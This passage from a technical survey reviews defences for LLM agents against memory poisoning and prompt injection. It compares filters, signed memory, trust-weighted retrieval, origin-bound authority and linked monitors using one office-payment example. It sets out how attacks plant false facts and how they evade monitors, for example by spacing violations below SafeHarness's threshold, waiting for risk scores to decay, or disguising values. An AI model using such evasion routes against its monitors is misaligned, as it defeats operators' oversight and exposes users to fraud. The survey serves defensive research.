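Prompt checks produce source labels and suspicion scores that can help protect memory. If the harness had attached the label "supplier's email" to the note of 3 March, the memory check on 10 April could have treated the note as the supplier's claim and not as something the assistant knew. CaMeL already attaches such labels to the data in its programs, but they last beyond the session only if the memory store saves them. Scores are useful even when they are too low to block a message. With a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.45 and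 0.01 both pass, but if the harness kept the scores, a later check could be more cautious about notes from the first email.

Prompt checks do little about content already in memory, such as the note of 3 March. If the harness didn't label the note when it was saved, nobody can reliably reconstruct the label from the note's wording.

A prompt filter cannot detect altered weights, and separating control from data does not remove the risk they pose. In CaMeL, a backdoored privileged model could write a harmful program itself, and the interpreter would run it unless a policy prohibited one of its steps.

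## Controlling what enters memory and what it may authorise

A false note does harm only if the agent writes it, the store keeps it, the harness retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it. The table shows which defences apply at each of these four stages in the office example.

| Stage | The supplier's claim | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The assistant turns the email into a note | Screening the text, recording its source |
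| Storage | The note stays in the store for five weeks | Signing entries, hashing those that should stay fixed |
| Retrieval | The harness adds the note to the prompt | Ranking entries by source, comparing them with one another |
| Use | The assistant is about to pay €9,000 | Limiting what the note can authorise |

### How entries reach the store

An agent can write to memory without the user asking it to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four routes. An outside text may order the agent to save something. The agent's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems relevant, which leaves the choice to the model. The harness may have the model summarise a long session before the prompt runs out of space. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. A filter that looks for commands in outside text can help only with the first route, because the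 other three don't need such a command.

The researchers built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes. Malicious content reached memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. False statements worded as ordinary facts reached memory 8% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes, which has a much looser rule about what to save. Repeating a claim so that a summary would treat it as important worked 45% of the time on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from the harness. A narrow rule about what to save is therefore a low-effort defence, although it makes the agent remember less.

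### Screening text for poison

The same researchers tried four prompt-injection defences on these attacks, then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning. Some attacks contain a recognisable pattern, such as an order to remember something. Others consist of false facts, invented records of past successes or harmful steps in an ordinary procedure. The table gives the percentage of inputs each defence flagged.

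| Defence | All poisoned inputs | Poison with a recognisable pattern | Fact-like poison | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0 | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
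| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6 | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, had the best balance but still missed a third of the attacks. The results of adaptation are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that it doesn't meaningfully help and that the weakness is structural. Retraining cut CommandSans's false positive rate from 45% to under 9%, and PIGuard flagged more than twice as much fact-like poison as before. PIGuard may only have learned how this benchmark words its false facts, and testing it on differently written attacks would check this. Every defence still missed more than half of the fact-like entries after adaptation.

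Filters miss these entries because nothing in their wording is wrong. A network guide that names a false login page as the standard one reads just like a guide that names the real page. To tell them apart, a filter needs a list of the company's login pages.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this with nearly the simplest poison possible. The memory store held long chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about past conversations. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, for example that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the store, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system, an open-source product from Karunanidhi's own company, screened every entry and accepted all 360.

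The screening caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections, and Karunanidhi argues from this that it is otherwise good. Most of that success had little to do with recognising injections, since a detector for leaked secrets accounted for 62 of the 83 percentage points. Many of the attacks contained text that looked like a password or key. Alongside the 83.2%, the paper's summary reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on harmless text full of suspicious words, but that rate is for a version without the language-model stage. The full version flagged 3.5%.

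A better screen would have the same problem with false facts, because text alone rarely shows whether a statement is true. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) gives a related proof that no fixed filter judging entries by content can guarantee protection, since an attacker can always write a fluent and relevant falsehood. The proof assumes that such a falsehood passes the filter, which may not be true if the filter can look up the right answer, for example in finance's approval records.

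### Signing and hashing stored entries

An attacker with access to the memory database can write to it directly, without going through the agent. Sharma's system, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, guards against this by signing each entry the agent saves through the approved route. A server uses a secret key to compute a hash of the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the harness discards any entry without a valid hash.

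Sharma tested this on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies. Entries inserted directly into the database misled the undefended agent 93 to 100% of the time and never misled the protected agent. But when an attacker added false entries through the normal route, the server signed them, and the attacks still succeeded 93 to 100% of the time.

Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from OWASP, stores hashes of entries that should never change, such as a user's account number, and raises an alarm when an entry no longer matches its hash. It also scans reads and writes for injected commands, leaked secrets and unusually large entries. A policy file determines whether the tool allows, edits, quarantines or blocks each suspicious entry.

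According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks in its benchmark and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. With so few harmless samples, the true false positive rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The attacks covered injected commands, tampering with protected entries, leaked secrets and oversized entries, but not plausible false facts, and none were adapted to the published rules. The developers planned to test adaptive attacks. The project leader acknowledged that encoding or splitting a secret could get it past the current detector, but knowing the rules would not help an attacker alter a hashed entry unnoticed.

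### Ranking entries by source

If poison gets into the store, the harness can still favour entries from trusted sources when it retrieves them. Karunanidhi's system scores each entry by adding up several terms, the most important of which are

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely the entry matches the query. Trust is 0 for an entry from an untrusted source and 0.7 for one from the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks above a trusted one whenever its advantage in similarity exceeds

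0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the weights the company shipped, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 and made the defence useless. Karunanidhi then changed w_t to 0.35 and w_s to 0.45, raising the margin to 0.544, and added two new stores. One contained the poison along with many harmless entries from untrusted sources. The other contained no poison, but its correct answers came from untrusted sources. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

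| Store | Source ignored | Shipped weights | Raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 30.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
| Poisoned, with harmless untrusted entries | 31.7 | not tested | 70.0 |
| Not poisoned, answers from untrusted sources | 85.8 | not tested | 4.2 |

The 70% figure overstates performance, because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so removing them lost nothing useful and also removed distractions. In the last store, the raised weight pushed every entry with a right answer out of the results. The same could easily happen with an email assistant, since much of what it needs to know comes from outside the company.

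Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for a score of this kind, because any weight strong enough to stop an attacker also excludes honest outside information. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, since it tested only two settings and none between them. The results are worse than Karunanidhi suggests in one respect, because with the raised weight, poison still made up 8.8% of the retrieved entries in the first store, while honest evidence in the last store disappeared completely. An attacker can word an entry to match a likely question, which an honest correspondent has no reason to do.

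Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved entries that come from untrusted sources. This would leave room for some honest outside information, no matter how strongly the attacker's entries matched the query. Nobody has tested this limit yet, and an attacker might fill the permitted share.

### Comparing answers from different entries

Sharma's second defence uses sampling to check whether an answer depends on a few suspicious entries. The harness retrieves the m most relevant signed entries and draws k of them at random. The model answers from those k entries, and a second model classifies the answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system repeats this n times and returns an answer from the most common category.

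If t of the m entries are poisoned, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

Sharma's certificate, a proven upper limit on the attack success rate, assumes the worst case, in which every sample with a poisoned entry produces a malicious answer. The probability that malicious answers win the vote is then at most

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)^i p^(n − i), summed over every i greater than n/2

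Sharma used m = 20, k = 5 and n = 5. With one poisoned entry, p is 0.75 and δ, the limit on the attack's success rate, is 10.4%. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The limit rises quickly as more entries are poisoned.

| Poisoned entries among 20 | Proven limit on attack success | Entries to retrieve for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

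The certificate therefore means little unless something else limits how many poisoned entries match a query. Karunanidhi's attack used three per question.

It also assumes that the judge recognises a malicious answer. In Sharma's tests, each question had a known right answer and a known malicious one. In the office example, the judge would need finance's records to recognise the false approval, and with those records the vote would be unnecessary.

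The proof also doesn't match the algorithm. It assumes that malicious answers need more than half the votes to win, but the algorithm picks whichever of three categories gets the most votes. With seven votes, three malicious answers would beat two correct ones and two that are neither. With five votes, two malicious answers could tie for first place. Requiring an outright majority would fix this.

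The method uses ten model calls per question instead of one, and correct answers to harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma also compared it with a simpler check modelled on an earlier defence, A-MemGuard. The model answers once with its memory and once without, and if the answers disagree, the system uses the one without. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against this check. Sharma calls the two methods comparable, but in 450 trials each, about 17 attacks succeeded against the simpler check and 36 against the ten-call method, so the simpler check probably did better. However, it would presumably also reject true entries about the policies of a company the model has never heard of, because the model cannot know those policies without its memory. The comparison covers only attack success, not how often this happened.

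### Limiting what an entry may authorise

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, accepts that false entries will enter memory and restricts what the agent may do because of them. Software outside the model, called the monitor, labels each entry with its origin when the agent writes it. The origin depends on the channel the content came through, and nothing in the text can change it.

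| Origin | What the entry may do |
|---|---|
| User or trusted tool | Support a consequential action, such as a payment |
| The agent's own notes | Inform answers |
| Untrusted outside source | Appear in answers, with its source, but authorise nothing |

A summary takes the lowest level of trust among its sources. If the agent summarises a supplier's email in its own words, the summary still counts as untrusted. When the agent passes untrusted text to a trusted tool, the result is also untrusted.

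Before the agent takes a consequential action, the monitor runs a fixed check.

1. It reads the value that matters for security from the tool call, such as the payee or the recipient.
2. It looks for untrusted entries among the retrieved memories that support this value. If it finds none, it allows the action.
3. If it finds any, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. Two are enough, for example the company's supplier register and the bank. Two services from the same vendor count as one.
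4. Without two such sources, it looks for the user's fresh approval of this exact action. The approval names the tool, value and amount, and works only once.
5. Without that approval, it refuses.

The check protects only the values it examines. In the office example, if it examined only the payee, the supplier register and the bank could both correctly confirm the account, and the €9,000 would still go out without finance's approval. To prevent this, the company would have to list the approval as a value that needs confirmation.

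Louck compared five defences on eight models from six developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some attacks planted a false entry directly. Others hid the entry's origin by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several entries that seemed to confirm one another. The table gives percentages averaged over the models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks with a hidden origin that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
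|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracking what an entry derives from | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Controlling data within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The zeros follow largely from the design, because every poisoned entry was labelled untrusted and the rule refuses unconfirmed actions that rest on such entries. Louck also wrote the rival defences as simplified rules. The rule modelled on CaMeL, which controls data within a session, treats all memory as clean, so it necessarily scores the same as no defence.

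The rule also worked in tests under some real conditions. Mem0, a memory product that rewrites entries as it stores them, did not erase the labels. Attacks on an agent using Mem0 succeeded half the time without the defence and in none of 96 trials with the defence. Louck also reproduced four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without the defence and never in 1,152 trials with it. When the labels were removed, the attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. When the option of confirmation by trusted sources was removed, still no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

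### What the origin labels depend on

All of Louck's guarantees, including the formal proof, assume that the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor labels its output as trusted. Requiring two sources in step 3 limits the damage. One compromised source never got a false value through, but two independent ones did 67% of the time. For the proof, Louck had a program check every reachable state of a small model with three memory entries and two sessions, then extended the result to larger systems partly by hand.

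The monitor also has to identify the sources of each note. An assistant that has read an email, a contract and a chat message may draw on any of them when it writes one. The cautious rule is to give the note the lowest trust level of anything in the prompt, but an assistant that reads email all day would then write hardly any notes that could authorise an action. Step 2 raises a similar problem, since the monitor has to identify which entries led the agent to choose a particular payee. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which Louck acknowledges an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Tracking each value through the program, as CaMeL does, would be more reliable.

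The last column of the table shows the burden the defence places on users. When a value comes from an untrusted entry and two trusted sources don't confirm it, the user has to approve even a legitimate action. Nobody has measured how often that would happen in a real office. The defence also leaves ordinary answers largely unprotected. If the clerk asks whether finance has approved the invoice, the assistant may repeat the supplier's claim, and the clerk may then confirm the payment. Showing the claim's source reduces this risk only if the clerk considers the source.

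### Keeping outside claims in a separate zone

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted memory entries away from the parts of the agent that act. It divides OpenClaw's memory into a trusted zone, an untrusted zone and a policy zone that the agent can't change. An Observer reads outside content and saves claims in the untrusted zone, but takes no outward action. A Planner and an Executor carry out the user's requests without reading the untrusted zone. A Gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone after checking it against the policy and trusted zones.

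Ma and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, including one that led the agent to copy its emails to an attacker. Across four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. The agent still completed the user's task in 458 trials. Most attacker claims remained in the untrusted zone, where they had no effect. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted three harmless facts in all 30 trials and an attacker's instruction in none of 30.

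The Gatekeeper is a language model, so its decisions are less predictable than Louck's fixed check. When Ma and colleagues removed the comparison with trusted memory, the Gatekeeper promoted attacker claims in 46 of 60 trials, although only five of those trials ended in a successful attack. They also tested two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw. One planted false evidence of approval, and the other split the instruction into harmless-looking pieces. Neither succeeded in 15 trials, but both tests used the same task and model, and 15 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. The separation between roles also relies on what the harness shows each role and which tools it offers, and the prototype has no operating-system lock to enforce it.

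### What retrieval logs can reveal

A company without such controls might look for poisoned memories in the agent's log of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that whether this works depends on how memory reaches the model. If the agent has to call a tool to read its memory, and the attacker's address is available only there, the log of a successful theft always shows a retrieval before the data leaves. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks. If the harness inserts memories into the prompt automatically, the log contains no retrieval. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, a detector flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent had retrieved the memory with a tool, and none of the 57 in which the harness had inserted it.

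Of the two agents in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, OpenClaw searches its memory with a tool, while Hermes receives a copy of its memory in its system prompt. A company could therefore look for the pattern in OpenClaw's log but not in Hermes's.

Even where the pattern appears, it is poor evidence of an attack, because an agent that looks up a colleague's address and then sends an email produces the same sequence. In tests on 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be real. An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that advice.

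Leong's limit applies only to logs of the agent's own tool calls. A harness can also record every memory it inserts, and common logging standards already have a format for this. Such a record would give Louck's monitor the list of retrieved entries it needs for step 2 and help an operator find and delete whatever the agent derived from a poisoned entry. But for an agent like Hermes, the record would list the same stored entries at the start of every session, so an operator couldn't use it to tell which had led to a payment.

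## Linking the monitors so that a warning in one layer affects the others

A company can run a prompt filter, a memory check and a tool check without connecting them. Each check then uses only its own evidence, and an action goes ahead if it passes every check. A finding too weak to justify blocking is lost when the check finishes. In a linked system, the checks write their findings to a shared record, so a weak suspicion about an email can lead to a stricter review of a payment that depends on it.

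A stack of unlinked monitors would have checked the supplier's email, the assistant's note and the €9,000 payment separately and passed each one. A linked system could have recorded that the note came from an outside email and required a closer check of any payment that relied on it. In the office example, that record would have to last five weeks, but most published systems keep theirs for a single session.

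### SafeHarness step by step

SafeHarness (2026) builds four connected checks into an agent's harness. In one example, a user asks the agent to share a customer list with a marketing firm. The agent opens the file, which also contains a planted instruction to email the list to someone else.

1. **Filtering.** Before the model reads the file, a filter searches it for known attack patterns and has a language model clean the text. If cleaning changes more than 15% of the text, the filter treats that as an injection too. It removes the instruction and tags the content as untrusted.
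2. **Verification.** Fixed rules normally give each tool call a risk score and settle the clear cases. After untrusted content, a language model must also review the next call and answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". If it is uncertain, a third tier asks whether the call came from the user's request or from an injection.
3. **Tool privileges.** Every tool belongs to one of five risk tiers: read-only, write, execute, network or destructive. The agent needs a signed token for each tool, which expires after ten minutes or 50 uses. The harness also blocks a tool whose description no longer matches its signed hash.
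4. **Recovery.** Every three steps, the harness saves a checkpoint that includes the agent's files and memory. If the third tier of verification finds an injection, the harness restores the last checkpoint and withdraws the most dangerous tier of tools. Further findings withdraw further tiers until the agent can only read. Five safe actions in a row restore one tier.

A checkpoint cannot recall a sent email, so earlier steps have to stop the theft. In the published log, the agent tries to email the list to the attacker, but the fixed rules block the call. The agent then shares the file with the marketing firm as requested. The log is puzzling because the filter had supposedly removed the attacker's address before the agent tried to use it.

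SafeHarness also records the source, author, time and hash of every memory entry. If someone changes an existing entry, or too many writes come from outside the system, the harness counts a violation.

### Counting violations

These violations go to a monitor that covers the last 20 actions. It also counts injections found by the filter, unsafe verdicts and blocked tool calls. The score is

v = (actions with a violation) / (actions in the window)

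If v exceeds 0.3, a language model has to review every later tool call, including those the fixed rules would have passed. Several doubtful actions can therefore lead to closer scrutiny even if none would alone.

When the window is full, it takes seven violations, a score of 0.35, to trip the monitor, because six give exactly 0.30. (One of the published logs shows the condition as "at least 0.30", in which case six would be enough.) The score can rise faster early in a session because the window holds fewer actions. For example, one violation among the first three actions gives 0.33.

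An attacker who knows the rule can stay below its threshold. If every fifth action is a violation, any 20 consecutive actions contain four, and the score never exceeds 0.2. Over 1,000 actions, the attacker gets 200 attempts without triggering the stricter review. The individual checks may still block each attempt, but if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 98%. If the attacker left five safe actions between attempts, the agent would also regain a tier of tools each time it lost one.

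Carrying the count across sessions might not help. One scenario in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) spreads five attack messages over 25 sessions of one message each. Even if the monitor detected all five, its score would peak at 0.25.

### What the SafeHarness tests measured

The developers used the first 200 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, a set of simulated tasks that an agent should either complete safely or refuse. The agent ran DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without extended reasoning, in three harnesses. The first alternated between reasoning and tool calls for up to five steps. The second added a model that criticised each proposed action, and the third kept a memory of learned skills.

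The agent worked on the tasks without an attack and under five kinds of attack: malicious text in the task, instructions hidden in tool results, altered tool descriptions, a fabricated conversation in which the user gave blanket permission, and all four combined. The table averages the published percentages over the three harnesses and both reasoning modes.

| Defence | Unsafe behaviour | Attack success | Tasks completed |
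|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 52.1 | 93.2 |
| Safety policy in the system prompt | 43.1 | 41.2 | 94.4 |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 50.2 | 47.6 | 93.3 |
| Pattern detection with a reasoning audit | 49.5 | 46.8 | 93.2 |
| SafeHarness | 33.5 | 30.4 | 90.2 |

The developers report average relative reductions of about 38% in unsafe behaviour and 42% in attack success, equal to about 21 and 22 percentage points. The agent still behaved unsafely a third of the time. A written safety policy alone achieved about half the improvement and did better than either of the filtering systems. The developers also write that unsafe behaviour fell by at least 22.7 points in every harness when the model used extended reasoning, but their table shows a fall of only 14.5 points in the harness with the critic.

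In the detailed results, "attack success" equals the rate of unsafe behaviour multiplied by the share of tasks completed, so any unsafe act during an attack seems to count, even one the attacker did not want. Without an attack, the agent behaved unsafely in 47.0% of completed tasks with no defence and 33.2% with SafeHarness. Much of the improvement therefore comes from reducing unsafe behaviour in general.

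The fabricated conversation was the hardest attack to stop. SafeHarness reduced its average success rate from 56.6% to 39.4%, but the attack still succeeded about 54% of the time in the harness with a skill memory. The combined attack's success rate fell further, from 61.2% to 33.4%.

The developers say that the feedback between checks was especially valuable against the combined attack, but they report no ablation that kept all four checks and switched off only the feedback. The comparison systems had different checks as well as fewer links, so we can't tell from the results how much the links contributed. In a published log from the simplest harness, the 20-action monitor forced a stricter review, which then identified the fabricated conversation as an injection, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the links changed the outcome.

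GPT-4o-mini both reviewed tool calls for SafeHarness and graded the final results. If it misclassified a harmful call as safe during the task, it could easily make the same error when grading. The developers acknowledge this risk and did not test attacks designed to evade SafeHarness.

The main measured drawback was a lower completion rate in the harness with the critic. Without extended reasoning, the rate fell from 86.5% to 77.9% overall, and from 81.5% to 69.5% when there was no attack. Each escalated call also needs at least one more model query, but the developers give no figures for the added delay or expense. SafeHarness covers six threat categories, none of which includes altered weights.

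### Records that hold more than a count

A violation count discards most of what the checks found. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, describe a system that passes on the finding itself. AgentWard has five protective stages, which the paper calls layers:

- a scan of skills, plugins and settings at the start
- screening of incoming text
- checks on changes to memory and standing instructions
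- a comparison of the planned action with the user's request
- controls on the commands the agent runs

In one worked example, a user installs a skill whose description doesn't match its contents. The evidence is too weak to block the skill, so the first stage records a warning. During an ordinary programming task, the agent then prepares to send a sensitive file to an outsider. The fourth stage checks this plan together with the earlier warning and finds that the plan exceeds the user's request. The fifth stage tightens the agent's permissions and blocks the attempt to read the file.

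Zhang and colleagues argue that the stages should use different kinds of checks. If they all looked for the same patterns, an attacker who learned to avoid those patterns could pass every stage. In their prototype for OpenClaw, a language model reviews the agent's decisions while fixed patterns identify dangerous commands. A later stage can also refuse an action that an earlier one approved.

The paper contains two worked examples but no measurements of attack success, false positives or delay. The prototype keeps its warnings for only one session, so a warning about the supplier's email on 3 March would be gone by 10 April. Zhang and colleagues also propose a lasting store of attack paths, which could help a later session recognise similar attacks.

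*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) keeps a running risk score for each session. At a moderate score, the system adds a warning to the prompt. At a higher score it blocks risky tools, and at a still higher one it stops the agent from starting other agents. Each contribution to the score expires after a set time, so one false alarm does not restrict the agent permanently, but an attacker can wait for the score to fall. If the scanning service fails, PRISM adds a limited amount to the score instead of stopping all work. This keeps the agent usable, though an attacker who could disable the scanner would face weaker checks.

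*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside supervisor of the same name that records what the agent has already tried to do. After blocking the agent from deleting a credentials file, for example, ClawSentry can recognise an attempt to delete the same file with another tool. A check that judged each call separately might miss that the second attempt repeats the first. On one benchmark, attacks hidden in otherwise legitimate tasks succeeded 39.55% of the time without ClawSentry and 2.61% with it, while task success barely changed. These figures are for the whole system and do not isolate the effect of its record of past attempts.

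A record can also capture the order of actions. Reading a sensitive file, encoding its contents and sending a message may each be legitimate, yet together they can amount to theft. *AgentTrust* (2026) stores several such sequences and raises the risk it assigns to the current action once enough steps have occurred in order. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) tracks values, so it can stop one agent from sending out something that another agent read from a protected source. Neither method requires an earlier violation, so spacing out suspicious actions would not be enough to defeat either one. An attacker can still look for an unlisted sequence or alter the value until the software no longer recognises it.

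### A defence that learns from its failures

The rules in these systems stay the same until someone edits them. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a defence that uses failures to rewrite its own rules. It has two editable parts. The policy is text in the prompt that tells the model how to judge authority and intent. The gate is a set of fixed rules that block tool calls with certain names or contents.

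The researchers run attacks on the agent and collect those that succeed. A language model decides whether each failure calls for a better policy or a better gate, then rewrites that part using separate prompts. The new version goes through another round of attacks. A failed tool call can therefore change the prompt that the agent reads before its next task.

The gate and the policy can each catch attacks that the other misses. After one attack that used a recognisable system command, the gate learned to block the command, but the policy let it through because of an unverified claim in the request that it was an authorised audit. In another case, an attacker asked for a software package that would steal credentials. The policy learned to refuse, but the gate missed the attack because its rule required two telltale terms to appear on the same line.

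Ruan and colleagues tested the results on attacks not used to revise the rules, with an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Best hand-written" means the lowest rate among three existing defences on that route.

| Route | No defence | Best hand-written | Gate only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 66.3 | 36.1 | 53.0 | 16.9 | 12.1 |
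| Indirect prompt injection | 20.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 13.9 |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.4 |

The paper's text gives different results for the combined version on the same four routes: 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%. It describes its figures as averages of four runs, but an appendix says the reported results come from one run. Both sets of figures are well below those for the hand-written defences, but the uncertainty is large for memory, where one figure is twice the other.

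Linking the parts did not always help. In a harder test, an attacker spread a harmful goal over several plausible requests. Attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time against the combined version and 4.8% against the policy alone. The difference is about six of 83 cases, so it may be due to chance. Ruan and colleagues suggest that sending many failures to the gate left the policy with fewer examples to learn general principles from. In one case, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from fragments, and neither the combined version's 18 gate rules nor its policy stopped it.

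Rewriting a defence's rules can also make it too strict. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the rules, poisoned-memory attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time, but the agent's score for completing the user's task during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. With GLM-5.2, that score rose to 85.9%. The result therefore depends heavily on the model chosen, and an operator would need to test ordinary work as well as attacks after each revision.

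Each memory test began with the malicious content already stored, and each skill test with the skill already installed. The researchers assume that no attacker can change the model's weights or the harness. The revised policy is part of the agent's standing instructions, so a company using a manifest would have to approve and hash every new version.

### Three detectors are weaker together than they look

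Suppose a prompt filter misses 30% of attacks, a memory check misses 40% and a tool check misses 50%. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

or 6%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a plausible false statement with no suspicious wording may defeat every check that looks for suspicious wording.

Now suppose one attack in five defeats all three detectors, while each detector still has the same overall miss rate. Among the other 80% of attacks, the filter must then miss (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 12.5%. The corresponding figures for the memory and tool checks are 25% and 37.5%. If these remaining misses are independent, the total share missed is

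0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 0.21

About 21% of attacks now get through, 3.5 times as many as before, although no individual detector has become worse. Adding more detectors with the same weakness could not reduce this share below 20%. This supports AgentWard's argument for using different mechanisms, but different software is not enough if all of it relies on the same evidence.

False positives accumulate too. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless tasks, independently of the others, at least one will flag

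1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

or 5.9% of them. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives but misses more attacks. The table compares the possible rules.

| Alarm when | Attacks caught if misses are independent | Attacks caught if one in five defeats all | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 94% | 79% | 5.9% |
| At least two fire | 65% | 68% | 0.12% |
| All three fire | 21% | 33% | 0.0008% |

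The shared weakness makes the first rule worse but slightly improves the other two, because the detectors now agree more often on the attacks they can recognise. The last column still assumes independent false positives. In practice, an unusual but legitimate email might set off all three detectors, so agreement would produce more false alarms than the table shows.

If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, 100,000 tasks contain 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless tasks. If the detectors are independent, raising an alarm whenever any one fires would catch 94 attacks and produce about 5,900 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real. Requiring two detectors to fire would catch 65 attacks and produce about 118 false alarms, so roughly a third of the alarms would be real.

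### Combining weak evidence

A linked system can also use findings too weak to trigger an alarm. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the probability of seeing it in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in harmless work. For example, if a slightly suspicious phrase appears in 6% of attacks and 2% of harmless emails, its likelihood ratio is 3.

Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any check runs. A suspicious phrase, an unusual memory entry and an unfamiliar recipient then have likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 5. If the findings are independent among attacks and among harmless tasks, the new odds are

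(1 / 1,000) × 3 × 4 × 5 = 0.06

The probability of an attack is therefore 0.06 / 1.06, or about 6%. That is almost 60 times higher than it was before the evidence, but the task is still probably harmless.

Full alarms can be much stronger evidence of an attack. The three detectors in the previous example catch 70%, 60% and 50% of attacks and each flag 2% of harmless tasks, which gives them likelihood ratios of 35, 30 and 25. If the detectors were independent and all three fired, the probability of an attack would be about 96%.

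Sharing findings can make such calculations wrong. Suppose the prompt filter warns a reviewing model about an email, and the reviewing model then flags the payment because of that warning. Treating the two flags as separate evidence would count the same email twice. If the three weak findings above all came from one phrase, their combined ratio might be closer to 5 than to 60, and the probability of an attack would be about 0.5%. A designer can reduce this problem by having the reviewing model assess the payment before it receives the warning. Testing the detectors together on the same cases would also show how often they duplicate one another's findings.

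### Blocking, escalating or asking a person

At a probability of 6%, automatic blocking would stop about 16 harmless tasks for every attack. Letting a €9,000 payment through would carry an expected loss of about €510, assuming the company could not recover the money, so it is clearly worth spending €5 of a clerk's time to confirm the approval with finance. Even at the original odds of 1 to 1,000, the expected loss would be about €9, which justifies confirming a payment this large with no warning from the monitors.

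A 6% chance of an attack would rarely justify interrupting someone before the agent reads a calendar. The response should depend on both the probability of an attack and the harm it could do. Logging may be enough for a low-risk action, and a doubtful action that the agent can easily undo might need only a second automated review. A person should confirm an uncertain payment or deletion, but a strong combination of independent alarms can justify blocking the action immediately.

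*Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) applies a similar rule to automated reviews. A small model settles clear cases, while a larger one examines destructive commands, messages to a mismatched recipient, and content that could change memory or future plans. ClawSentry also reserves the reviews that need more computation for unclear cases. Its language-model reviews equalled 13.8% of the number of calls its fixed rules handled, and its most thorough reviews equalled 1.37%.

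A clerk who has to confirm a payment needs evidence that could not have come from the suspected attack, such as the finance department's own record shown beside the invoice.

### How warnings about the weights could enter

None of the linked systems described here uses evidence that someone has altered the weights. ClawSentry and PRISM explicitly exclude such attacks, and HARD assumes a fixed model. AgentWard's initial scan covers settings, plugins and skills, but not the model. The following is therefore a sketch of how existing checks might be connected.

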